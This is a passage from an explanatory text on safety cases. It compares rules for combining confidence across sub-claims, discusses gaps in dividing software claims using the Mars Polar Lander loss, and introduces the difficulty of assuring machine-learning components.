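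0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The developer who multiplies the doubts would report 1%, but the true figure is over five times higher. Further simulations based on the same survey could never bring the true figure below 5%.

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram showing which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, the software and the oracle, which is whatever determines if a test has passed, both depend on the same specification, so an error in the specification can produce both faulty software and an oracle that passes it. In their invented figures, the oracle is at least 70% likely to be right when the specification is right, and at most 2% likely when the specification is wrong. Such a network can't be generated automatically from a safety case, because the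 diagram of claims doesn't record these dependencies.

The same considerations apply when teams divide the work. If the battery team and the navigation team both study fires after collisions, the second study could cut the doubt from 10% to 1% or not at all, depending on whether its methods differ from the first study's. If the teams disagree about these fires, the overlap has exposed a mistake. But overlap also adds maintenance, because a new battery may invalidate evidence in both teams' parts of the safety case, and someone has to check both.

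### Averaging over a partition

When sub-claims cover separate cases, their patches don't touch. The overlap term is zero and the areas simply add up. Assessors usually find it easier to judge confidence within each part than to judge an area, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply that local confidence by the part's weight, which is its share of the concerns:

conf(parent) = weight(1) × conf(1) + … + weight(n) × conf(n)

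The weights must add up to one. Suppose 60% of the concerns about the robot involve a collision alone, 30% a battery fire alone, and 10% everything else, including both together. Let confidence in the three sub-claims be 90%, 95% and 80%, the figures that Bloomfield and Rushby use for two unnamed hazards. Then:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

With 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete, the result is 0.905 × 0.99, or about 89.6%.

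A simpler case makes it easier to see what this average measures. Take two hazards, collision and fire, with equal weights and 90% confidence in each sub-claim, so that the average is 90%. The parent claim is that the robot is acceptably safe, which requires adequate controls on both hazards. Now imagine 100 robot designs, each with this same safety case. Ten have inadequate collision controls and ten have inadequate fire controls, but these may or may not be the same designs:

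| Designs with both faults | Designs with no faults | Chance that a random design copes with its next incident |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the faults always occur together) | 90 | 90% |
| 1 (the faults are independent) | 81 | 90% |
| 0 (the faults never occur together) | 80 | 90% |

The last column assumes that the next incident is equally likely to be a collision or a fire, so the average is the probability that the robot copes with one incident, chosen according to those weights. The probability that all the robot's controls are adequate is 81% under independence and could be as low as 80% without it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the robot onto the streets usually needs this second probability, because a fleet is likely to meet both hazards over years of service.

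Bloomfield and Rushby derive the average from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of the parts is the real situation. This is true of a single incident, and would also be true if the assessors believed that the design had one potentially dangerous weakness but were unsure which hazard it involved. But Bloomfield and Rushby present the result as confidence in the parent claim, which is misleading when the parent claim covers every case. For the robot with three sub-claims, the average is 90.5%, while the probability that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68.4%, if they are independent, and could be as low as 65% if they are not. A partition doesn't remove this difference, because the controls for two kinds of trip could both be faulty even if no trip is of both kinds.

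The choice of reading also affects which work a developer should prioritize. Suppose a month's work could raise confidence either in the collision sub-claim from 90% to 95%, or in "everything else" from 80% to 95%. The collision work would raise the average more, to 93.5% rather than 92%. But the work on "everything else" would do much more to raise the probability that all three sub-claims are true, bringing it to 81.2% rather than 72.2%.

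### When every sub-claim has to be true

For a deductive step, the parent claim can be false only if at least one sub-claim is false, or the side-claim is. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(1) + doubt(2) + … + doubt(n)

This rule, the sum of doubts, is the most cautious. It gives the minimum confidence that all the sub-claims are true, however they are related, and that minimum is zero if the doubts add up to more than 100%. The confidence equals this minimum when no two sub-claims can be false together. If the sub-claims are independent, it is the product of their individual confidences, which is slightly higher.

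Often one sub-claim only makes sense once another is true. Confidence then comes from a chain of conditional probabilities, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the cumulative case:

conf(1 and 2 and 3) = conf(1) × conf(2 given 1) × conf(3 given 1 and 2)

Their example comes from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, who applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system would not enable dangerous cyberattacks. Part of it concerns novel attacks. Since nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, the argument depends on taking the system offline quickly once such an attack occurs. The parent claim is that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the system offline takes at most seven days. It has three sub-claims:

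- Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top claim in the safety case becoming false.

The limits add up to seven days, but they support the parent claim only with a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. If a committee meets only on Mondays, the wait could make the parent claim false even though all three sub-claims are true.

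Barrett and colleagues used invented probabilities to illustrate the calculation. Each sub-claim had evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown resembled real conditions. Multiplying the confidence in the two gave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% for detection, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for the update and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% for the shutdown. The product of these three is 21.8%, or 17.4% after including 80% confidence in the side-claim about delays. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence, because the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115% even without any doubt about delays.

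They also recorded two defeaters, one about novel attacks that had gone undetected for many weeks and one about pressure on managers to keep the system running. Under their assumptions, refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. Comparisons like this can help a team decide what to investigate even if nobody trusts the absolute numbers.

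Bloomfield and Rushby, who leave out the side-claim about delays, argue that 21.8% is exact here and doesn't rely on independence. The later sub-claims are already worded conditionally ("within five days of detection"), so the three confidences are the terms multiplied in the chain rule. This holds only if the assessors estimated the later confidences as conditional on the earlier sub-claims. Barrett and colleagues point out that the activities may share a budget, staff and research, so a shortage that slows detection could also slow the shutdown.

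Another reason to treat 21.8% as a minimum is that the sub-claims are sufficient for the parent claim but not necessary. The calculation leaves out every way of meeting the deadline except the planned one. For example, if detection takes two days and the update takes three, the detection sub-claim is false, but the system can still be offline within the week.

The example has seven components that need a probability: three judgements about evidence, the three side-claims attached to them and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues asked how high each probability would have to be, if all were equal, for 95% confidence in the parent. Under the sum of doubts, each component can have a seventh of the 5% doubt, so it needs 99.29% confidence. Under the product, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. The choice of rule hardly matters at such high levels. The number of components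 matters much more, and with a hundred, each would need about 99.95%.

Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about future events. They also observe that under both rules a more thorough case can score worse, since every added claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. They mention deliberate overlap as a possible remedy but don't work it through. Two independent strands at about 91.5% each would bring a component to 99.3%. The gain depends on how independent the strands are. Two strands at 99% each leave a doubt of 0.01% if they are independent, but 1% if one repeats the other.

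### Seven answers from three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules for a step with three sub-claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. The table gives their results in ascending order.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; relationship unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | All must be true; independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
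| Cumulative | All must be true; each builds on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Simple average | Separate parts with equal weights | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
| Containment | One strand covers all that the others do | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Independent strands for the same claim | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

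The cumulative row uses separate conditional estimates of 89% and 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby's stated weighted average of 0.865 is correct, but they print the last two confidences in the wrong order, which would give 0.86.

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. Some of this range comes from different facts about the evidence, such as whether two methods share a flaw. The rest arises because the top three rows give the chance that every sub-claim is true, while the others show how much of the concern the sub-claims remove. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported "85% confidence" unless the assessor names the rule used.

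Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for every step. They now keep these for special cases, because both give very low figures near the top of a large argument, whatever its structure. Earlier, they saw such numbers as useful mainly for assessing leftover doubts and for less critical systems, where a developer may accept lower confidence to save effort.

### Classifying arguments by their overlap

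The idea of choosing a rule to suit the overlap is older. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, distinguished four types of argument, using a system with ten safety requirements as their example. They used Dempster–Shafer theory, in which an assessor divides belief between "sufficient", "insufficient" and "undecided" instead of giving one probability. Suppose an assessor's belief in formal verification, which is mathematical proof about a program, is 0.5 sufficient and 0.2 insufficient, and belief in testing is 0.7 and 0.1. Their rules then give these results:

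| Type | Requirements verified | Requirements tested | Belief that the support is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1–10 | 1–10 | 0.815 |
| Containment | 1–4 | 1–10 | 0.746 |
| Overlap | 1–4 | 4–10 | 0.651 |
| Disjoint | 1–3 | 4–10 | 0.640 |

Ayoub and colleagues handle a partial overlap by splitting the requirements into separate groups. In the third row, verification alone covers three requirements, both methods cover requirement 4, and testing alone covers six. They combine the two beliefs for requirement 4, then take a weighted average of the three groups. So an assessor can always redraw overlapping sub-claims as a partition, if belief in a body of evidence applies equally to each piece of it.

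Ayoub and colleagues treat a gap as one more part, with a weight but no support. Their worked example lists three hazards, one of which has no evidence, and this reduces belief from 0.726 to 0.484. Assessors then give a 30% weight to hazards occurring together, which the argument ignores. They also discover that three more hazards are missing from the list, which halves the remaining belief to 0.169. Ayoub and colleagues expect an expert to reject the case. In Assurance 2.0, the missing hazards would make the side-claim about completeness false, and the developer would have to repair the argument before any calculation took place.

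Cyra and Górski, whose method Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss, use four types of argument as well. "Alternative" and "complementary" arguments correspond roughly to diversity and partition, though a complementary argument may have a gap. The other two types are lists of conditions. One false premise refutes the conclusion if the conditions are necessary and sufficient, but only leaves it unsupported if they are merely sufficient.

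Ayoub and colleagues left out these lists because, they argue, no single premise in a safety case should be so important. If one is, they say, a reviewer can check it directly without any aggregation. This seems wrong for many safety claims, because if the robot's brakes don't work, it is unsafe however good the evidence is about its battery, lights and map.

### Can a good average conceal a bad hazard?

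The best-known criticism of such methods targets this weakness. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods and found implausible results in nine. They had no suitable example for testing the other three.

In one test, Graydon and Holloway extended an example from Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards. With good evidence that every hazard is controlled, belief that the argument is sufficient comes to 0.801. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that mostly counts against the claim (0.05 sufficient, 0.90 insufficient). The total fell only to 0.765, which would still pass, even though the developer has probably failed to control that hazard.

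Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach the calculation, because reviewers must first accept every sub-claim as true and nobody would accept that one. This excludes flagrantly bad sub-claims, but reviewers may still accept mediocre ones. Suppose they accept 19 sub-claims at 99% confidence and one at 80%. With equal weights the average is 98%, but the chance that all twenty are true is 66% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that one poor sub-claim among many has little effect on the average, and suggest also checking the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts to help find it.

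Graydon and Holloway also object that the result can depend on how finely an author divides the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two sub-claims at 95% and 50%, whose simple average is 72.5%. If an author splits the stronger one into ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that a partition should follow natural divisions, and that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. There is a better answer in their own formula. The original sub-claim carried half the weight, so each of its ten pieces should carry a twentieth:

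10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.725

The average doesn't change. The error comes from giving every sub-claim equal weight, as did all the published examples Graydon and Holloway examined that used weights for hazards. But choosing correct weights requires judging how much of the total concern each hazard represents, and the papers they reviewed gave little guidance on how to do that.

Careless splitting causes a similar problem for the product. If a claim is split into ten independent pieces, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. If the original claim deserved 95%, each piece should get about 99.5%, because a narrower claim is easier to satisfy. An assessor who gives each piece the original 95% will get too high a result with equal weights and too low a result with the product.

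In another example, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that a hazard list is complete. They used a method by Zhao and colleagues, which builds a standard Bayesian network for each step, to assess an argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated hazards A and B. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% increased confidence in safety only to 90.0%. Cutting it to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that the list is incomplete, reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

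Bloomfield and Rushby's method of multiplying by confidence in the side-claim is a clear improvement here. If confidence in the combined sub-claims is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. They would reject the argument before calculating the second figure, which means only that the argument provides almost no support. The system might still be safe if the missing hazards were minor.

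Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that the inventors of these methods mostly offered one worked example with a plausible answer, which can't show that a method gives trustworthy answers in general. Among the few exceptions, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge a set of arguments on a five-point scale. The students' answers differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. But when the same students judged the same argument twice, their answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points.

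Graydon and Holloway propose more demanding tests: whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method avoids several of the known counterexamples, but they too support it with derivations and worked examples rather than such tests. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully comment on the probabilities.

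## Why is software hard to divide without gaps?

A confidence calculation covers only the sub-claims that someone has listed. For a mechanical part, engineers can list most of the ways it can fail by studying the part. A valve can stick open, stick shut, leak or burst, and engineers can estimate how often each happens from the records of thousands of similar valves. No such list exists for software. A program doesn't corrode or crack, and every copy is identical. When a program on sound hardware does something dangerous, the cause is a mistake in its design, and there are too many possible mistakes to list.

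The mistake may lie in the specification, which sets out what the program should do. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, covers the computers that protect nuclear plants and describes specification defects as a significant cause of failure even in highly reliable systems. Comparing the code with the specification won't expose such a defect, because a careful programmer will have reproduced it in the code.

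### Six ways to divide a claim about software

Take the parent claim that the delivery robot's software never makes the robot endanger anyone. An author could divide it in any of these ways:

| Divide by | Example of the list | What would make it complete | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Camera software, route planner, brake controller | Every piece of code that runs, and every way the pieces affect each other | Harm from components that each work correctly |
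| Function | Steering, stopping, detecting people | Everything the software does, intended or not | Functions that conflict |
| Hazard | Collision, battery fire, blocking a kerb | Every way the robot can do harm, and every way software can contribute | Unlisted hazards and combinations |
| Requirement | "Start braking within 300 milliseconds" | Requirements that together guarantee safety | Whatever their authors did not foresee or write down |
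| Life-cycle stage | Specification, design, coding, testing, updates | Every step at which an error could enter | Meaning lost between one stage and the next |
| Operating mode | Driving, waiting, charging | Every state the software can be in, and every change of state | Faults that start in one mode and do harm in another |

Most safety cases use several of these, one below another.

Components are the easiest to list, because the developer has a record of what it installed. The connections between them are harder to list, because twenty components make 190 pairs, and two components can affect each other without exchanging any messages. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly thinks that dividing by component suits systems whose parts need different levels of assurance, but warns that safety is not a "sum of parts" property. He quotes a suggestion from a British defence standard to have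 a separate case for each software subsystem and one more to justify the combination.

Dividing by function puts everything about stopping, for example, in one place, even if four components contribute to it. This becomes harder when functions interact. The robot might have one function that pulls it aside for cyclists and another that keeps it out of driveways, and on a narrow pavement it can't do both. Kelly suggests either discussing such conflicts under every function involved, which is easier to follow, or collecting them in a separate part of the case, which is easier to maintain. Dividing by hazard raises the same problem, and it also doesn't match the way companies organise work. Kelly expects that a developer who did this would need a project team for each hazard.

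Requirements make convenient sub-claims because testers can check them one at a time. But a program can pass every test and still be dangerous if the requirements together don't ensure safety. Dividing by life-cycle stage includes the question of whether they do. Bishop and colleagues start with two sub-claims: that the specification is adequate to keep the plant in a safe condition, and that the software implements the specification correctly. If both are true, the software does its job. Other authors instead argue that the developer followed a suitable process at each stage. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* that this approach assumes that software developed to stricter standards is less prone to critical failures.

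Dividing software by operating mode can leave a gap even when the modes cover all of the time without overlapping. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on arrival at Mars in December 1999, had software that was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if no command arrived from Earth for a set period. This worked on the way to Mars. After landing, the software would not start its countdown until it had received a command on the surface. If the main receiver failed during the descent, no command could arrive, so the countdown would never start. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, describes several tests that ran from the descent into surface operations. In each one, the testers sent commands to the landed spacecraft to set up the fault they wanted to study, so they never tested what happened when no command arrived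 after landing, which would have exposed the mistake. The investigators found the mistake while looking for the cause of the loss, but thought it was unlikely to be the cause.

### Parts that fail together

Engineers often install two of something so that one can fail without causing harm. Suppose each of two braking computers fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. But if both run the same program, and a defect in that program causes the failures, they fail in the same situations, so both still fail on one demand in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues warn that software defects can defeat redundancy in this way. A safety case with one accurate sub-claim about each computer would omit the risk that both fail together.

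The same weakness can affect rules that let redundant components share a requirement. The car safety standard ISO 26262 grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. De Oliveira, Braga and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Pattern to Argue the Compliance of System Safety Requirements Decomposition* that A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, so two components that each meet B can together satisfy D. Their outline argument has an optional sub-claim that the components are independent. They accept this sub-claim if the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, shows that all the components must fail before the hazard occurs. This does not establish independence, because the failures may all have one cause. In their example, a car loses all braking only if four brake units fail, but a single defect could stop all four if they run the same code.

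Shared data creates connections that a diagram of components may not show. Aircraft traditionally had separate computers for each system, which made it hard for a navigation fault to reach the engine controls. Kelly describes a newer arrangement, integrated modular avionics, in which many functions run on common hardware. A failure in one function can then spread to others through shared memory or a shared communications line.

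Timing also connects the parts of a software system. Bishop and colleagues work through a simplified protection system with one computer, whose operating system repeats a fixed cycle. In each cycle, it reads inputs, runs the application, waits for it to finish, writes the results, handles operator requests and tests itself. They divide the claim that the software performs its functions correctly into eight sub-claims. These cover the structure of the operating system, its data transfers, the side effects of operator requests and self-tests, the application, and whether the installed program matches the analysed source code.

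The list is careful, but according to the paper it leaves out timing, the only way the application can affect the operating system. If a cycle should last 50 milliseconds and the application takes 60, the computer could work out the right response but deliver it too late.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The fault that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander lay in how its parts fitted together. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. As soon as one sensor did so, the software would shut down the descent engines, which had to stop within 50 milliseconds or the lander might tip over. The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. According to JPL, the descent probably went as follows:

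1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded and at least one sensor falsely indicated touchdown. The software, which read each sensor 100 times a second, got two touchdown readings in a row and stored a record that the leg had landed.
2. The false signal ended, but the record remained.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was wrongly indicating touchdown. By now they were all reading correctly, so they passed.
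4. The software was now free to act on a landing. It had a record of one from a sensor that had passed its check, so it turned off the engines.

The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so over the last 40 metres its speed would have risen to:

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

Casani (2000), who chaired the investigation, gives the same figure in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* and compares it with an intended landing speed of 2.4 metres per second.

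The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators couldn't rule out other causes, but they had little doubt about this one. In tests, the false signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. The lander took a reading every 10 milliseconds, so any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two touchdown readings in a row. The investigators also had engineers unfold the legs of a similar lander twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal that long.

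The requirements for the touchdown software can be set out like a step in a safety case. The parent claim would be that the software shuts down the engines when the lander touches down and not before. The specification gave four requirements, which serve as the sub-claims:

- The software checks all three sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing.
- It can do this both before and after it becomes free to act on a landing.
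- When it becomes free to act, it marks as failed any sensor that indicates touchdown on two consecutive readings.
- It registers a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any one good sensor.

The software did all four of these things. The requirements for the whole system, one level up, also barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. The software specification omitted this requirement. The missing sub-claim is that no reading from above 40 metres can affect the shutdown. The missing side-claim is that the software requirements preserve everything in the system requirements. Casani testified that the software "was not properly implemented", which is true by the system requirements, but a tester working from the software specification would have found nothing wrong.

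Restoring the sentence might not have been enough. It was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals but mentioned neither. A programmer could have taken it to mean only that the engines must stay on above 40 metres, which the software already ensured. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) makes it a basic principle that decomposing a safety requirement must preserve its intent, which is difficult if nobody has written the intent down.

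A separate, sensible requirement to keep the processor's workload constant made matters worse. Sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the software had to start reading the sensors well before landing. If it had started at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways in which the landing could fail. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal, but they had no concerns about it after the contractor described how the software was designed and tested. The gap was further down the argument, in the support for the claim that this hazard was controlled, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

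Engineers nearly found the mistake in testing. In June 1998, they unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again. They also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and their confidence grew when the software handled it correctly. An engineer found the mistake while testing the next lander, after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines cut out anyway. The fix was one line of code that clears the old record.

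### Guide words for software failures

The engineers had tested a constant false signal but not a brief one. Guide words are prompts that help analysts avoid such omissions. An analyst takes each signal or message in a design and asks what would happen if it failed in each of several standard ways. The method comes from the chemical industry, and a common set for software has five words:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example from the lander |
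|---|---|---|
| Omission | An expected signal does not arrive | A leg lands and its sensor gives no signal |
| Commission | A signal arrives when there should be none | A sensor indicates touchdown as the legs unfold |
| Early | The signal arrives too soon | The shutdown command comes just before contact |
| Late | The signal arrives too late | The shutdown command comes a second after contact |
| Wrong value | The content of the signal is wrong | The radar gives 40 metres when the height is 400 |

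De Oliveira and colleagues, for example, describe the total loss of braking as an omission by all four brake units.

For a single signal, the five words come close to covering every possibility. When there should be no signal, the only failure is to send one, and when there should be a signal, it can be absent, mistimed or wrong. The words overlap because a very late signal has the same effect as none, and the lander's false touchdown signal could count as either commission or early. The overlap does no harm when the aim is to prompt questions, but an analyst who attached a probability to each word could count the same failure twice.

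The list of signals is harder to complete than the list of words. If one function corrupts another's memory, the diagram may have no arrow to examine. Analysts also use guide words to compare a signal with what the designers intended, so the method works poorly when the intention is wrong. Combinations of failures soon become unmanageable too. Twenty signals and five words give 100 questions about single failures, but 4,750 about failures of two different signals at once. Analysts can also answer a good question incorrectly, as happened with the lander's fault tree.

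### Arguing at every level of the design

A software safety argument has to cover more than known failure modes. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly criticize an earlier set of patterns by Weaver for concentrating on how a design dealt with those failure modes. (A pattern is an outline argument with blanks for the details of a particular system.) They also object that Weaver considered at only one point whether the design still met the original safety requirements. Software goes through several levels of design, from broad requirements to code, and something can go wrong at each.

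Their own patterns, developed at the University of York, begin with the hazards to which the software could contribute. For each hazard, the author lists the possible contributions and supports a side-claim that this list is complete and correct. The argument then works down through the levels of design. Each safety requirement at a level gets a sub-claim, and two side-claims accompany them:

- The requirements at this level adequately capture those from the level above.
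- The developer has dealt with any new hazardous failures that could arise at this level, including mistakes in the design itself.

For the Mars Polar Lander, the side-claim about capturing requirements would have been false at the step from system to software. The pattern alone wouldn't have revealed the missing sentence, but the author would have needed evidence for the side-claim. The obvious way to get it was to compare the two sets of requirements line by line, which would have been quick because one had three items and the other had four.

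However, the patterns let an author leave out either side-claim at a given level or replace it with an assumption, though Hawkins and Kelly warn that an assumption would greatly weaken the argument. To show that a design contains no hazardous mistakes, the author may argue from the quality of the design process without examining the design. The lander's developers could have made a respectable argument of this kind. JPL found that their software reviews were well defined and well attended, although the engineer responsible for the touchdown sensors was absent. The patterns also assume that somebody has already identified every hazard of the whole system, and leave it to the wider safety case to support that assumption.

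### Building the argument from hazard analysis

A safety case may cite a long hazard analysis as a single item of evidence, leaving the reader to work out how each hazard led to a change in the design. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers a pattern that sets out these links. The pattern draws on three methods. Fault-tree analysis traces a harmful event back to its causes. Failure modes and effects analysis works out what would happen if a part failed. System-theoretic process analysis identifies when each command that controls a system would be unsafe.

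For every cause the analysts find, the argument must identify a countermeasure and show that the developer put it in place and that it works. In Gleirscher and Carlan's example, a train could leave with its doors open if an optical encoder and some additional infrared sensors all failed, and the countermeasure is more robust sensors. In a separate branch, the door controller miscalculates the door's position, and the countermeasure is a check for inconsistent data. Gleirscher and Carlan argue that this approach reduces the temptation to look only for favourable evidence, because the analysts look for hazards before anyone argues that the system is safe.

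The pattern covers single failures that are hazardous on their own and hazardous events at the level of the whole system. Gleirscher and Carlan describe these as a large subclass of the important hazards, so they don't claim to cover every important hazard. For simplicity, they leave out common causes, such as dirt that blocks both the encoder and the infrared sensors at once. The pattern also concentrates on failures that analysts rank as likely or high-risk. This works better for sensors, which have failure records, than for design mistakes that nobody suspects.

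Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern with 18 master's students, who worked in groups of three on a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Four of the six groups could apply the pattern directly to their own analyses. The trial suggests that trained students can use the pattern, but it didn't measure whether their arguments had fewer gaps. Gleirscher and Carlan leave for future work how to argue that the hazard analysis itself is trustworthy.

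### Modules and contracts

Kelly recommends dividing the safety case into modules with explicit interfaces, to stop safety objectives from "falling down the cracks" between teams. Each module lists the claims it supports, the evidence it contains, the conditions it assumes and everything it needs from other modules. Where one module relies on another, the teams record the agreement in a contract. They must also check that the modules' assumptions are consistent. For example, a software module that assumes the robot never exceeds six kilometres an hour can't support a safety case for a robot that can reach ten kilometres an hour.

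Kelly's example is a system with three functions, each with its own safety claim. A separate module supports the claim that the functions are independent, so the case covers interference between them separately.

Contracts also limit the work that follows a change. If a team replaces the contents of its module but still fulfils the contract, the other teams should not have to revise theirs. How well this works depends on where the boundaries lie. In *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, Bates, Bate and McDermid first divided a computer system into a software module and a hardware module. These had too many potential links between them, although together they seemed to cover everything. A third module was added for matters that depend on both, such as how the program behaves when it runs and whether the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can be trusted.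 They expected a hardware change to affect mainly the hardware module and parts of the shared one, provided that the new hardware introduced no new hazards involving the software.

Shared aircraft computers need more than this, because their operators want to rearrange the software later. If ten functions can each run on any of four processors, there are 1,048,576 possible arrangements. Kelly suggests making a single argument that the common infrastructure keeps each function's memory separate and that any interference over the communications lines is predictable and manageable. The case for each function can then rely on that argument. This greatly reduces the number of interactions to examine, but a mistake in the shared argument would affect every function that relies on it.

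A contract can only cover dependencies that somebody recognises. For the Mars Polar Lander, a contract might have stated that the touchdown sensors can give a false signal for up to 33 milliseconds when the legs unfold, and the software team could have seen that this was long enough for two readings. But the engineers who tested the legs would have had to know that this detail mattered, and JPL's investigators suspected that nobody had told them how the software detected a landing.

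## Why are machine-learning components harder still?

The Mars Polar Lander's software had written requirements, and once engineers found its fault, they could repair it with one line of code. A delivery robot's pedestrian detector has no written description of what a pedestrian looks like, and no single line of code that could be corrected in the same way. Its developer collects thousands of images, pays people to mark the pedestrians in them, and trains a neural network on the result. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the marks. The finished detector is a long calculation with those weights.

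### No full specification to divide

Developers often choose machine learning because they can't write the specification. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason for using it in perception, which means working out from sensor data what is around a vehicle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap". For example, a human driver asked to watch for pedestrians knows without being told that this includes a child in a dinosaur costume. AMLAS says that in an open environment even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to produce, let alone a complete one.

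Their own example begins with a car 50 metres from a crossing, whose detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the network, this turns into requirements such as these:

- It locates a person to within 5 pixels.
- It detects anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It works throughout a defined range of lighting.
- It detects people whatever their pose.

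Testers can check all four requirements, but the second permits errors in any 7% of cases. If 2% of the people at a crossing use wheelchairs, the detector could miss every one of them and still pass.

It would be unrealistic to require a learned component to make no errors. Adler and Klaes (2022) report in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the strictest grade of conventional safety function is allowed one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks misclassified between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, so even the best had an error rate at least ten times the target. A sub-claim about a learned component therefore has to tolerate some errors, and the safety of the robot depends on where those errors occur.

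### Neurons and slices

Conventional software can be divided into components with separate jobs. A neural network's artificial neurons can also be listed completely, but one neuron usually contributes to many answers and each answer depends on many neurons, so "this neuron works correctly" has no clear meaning. Some researchers have measured how thoroughly a set of tests activates the neurons, much as software testers check that their tests run every line of a program. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions about pictures, cites later evidence that increasing this coverage does not necessarily help testers find defects. It judges a set of tests by the failures they expose.

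One can also divide the inputs by how well the network handles them. Researchers call a group of inputs with an unusually high error rate a weak slice. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, gave a widely used image classifier 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Its first answer was something other than "person" for 5.6% of the photographs overall, but for 69% of those showing women in hats. The classifier had probably treated the hat as the main object, since "artifact" was a frequent wrong answer.

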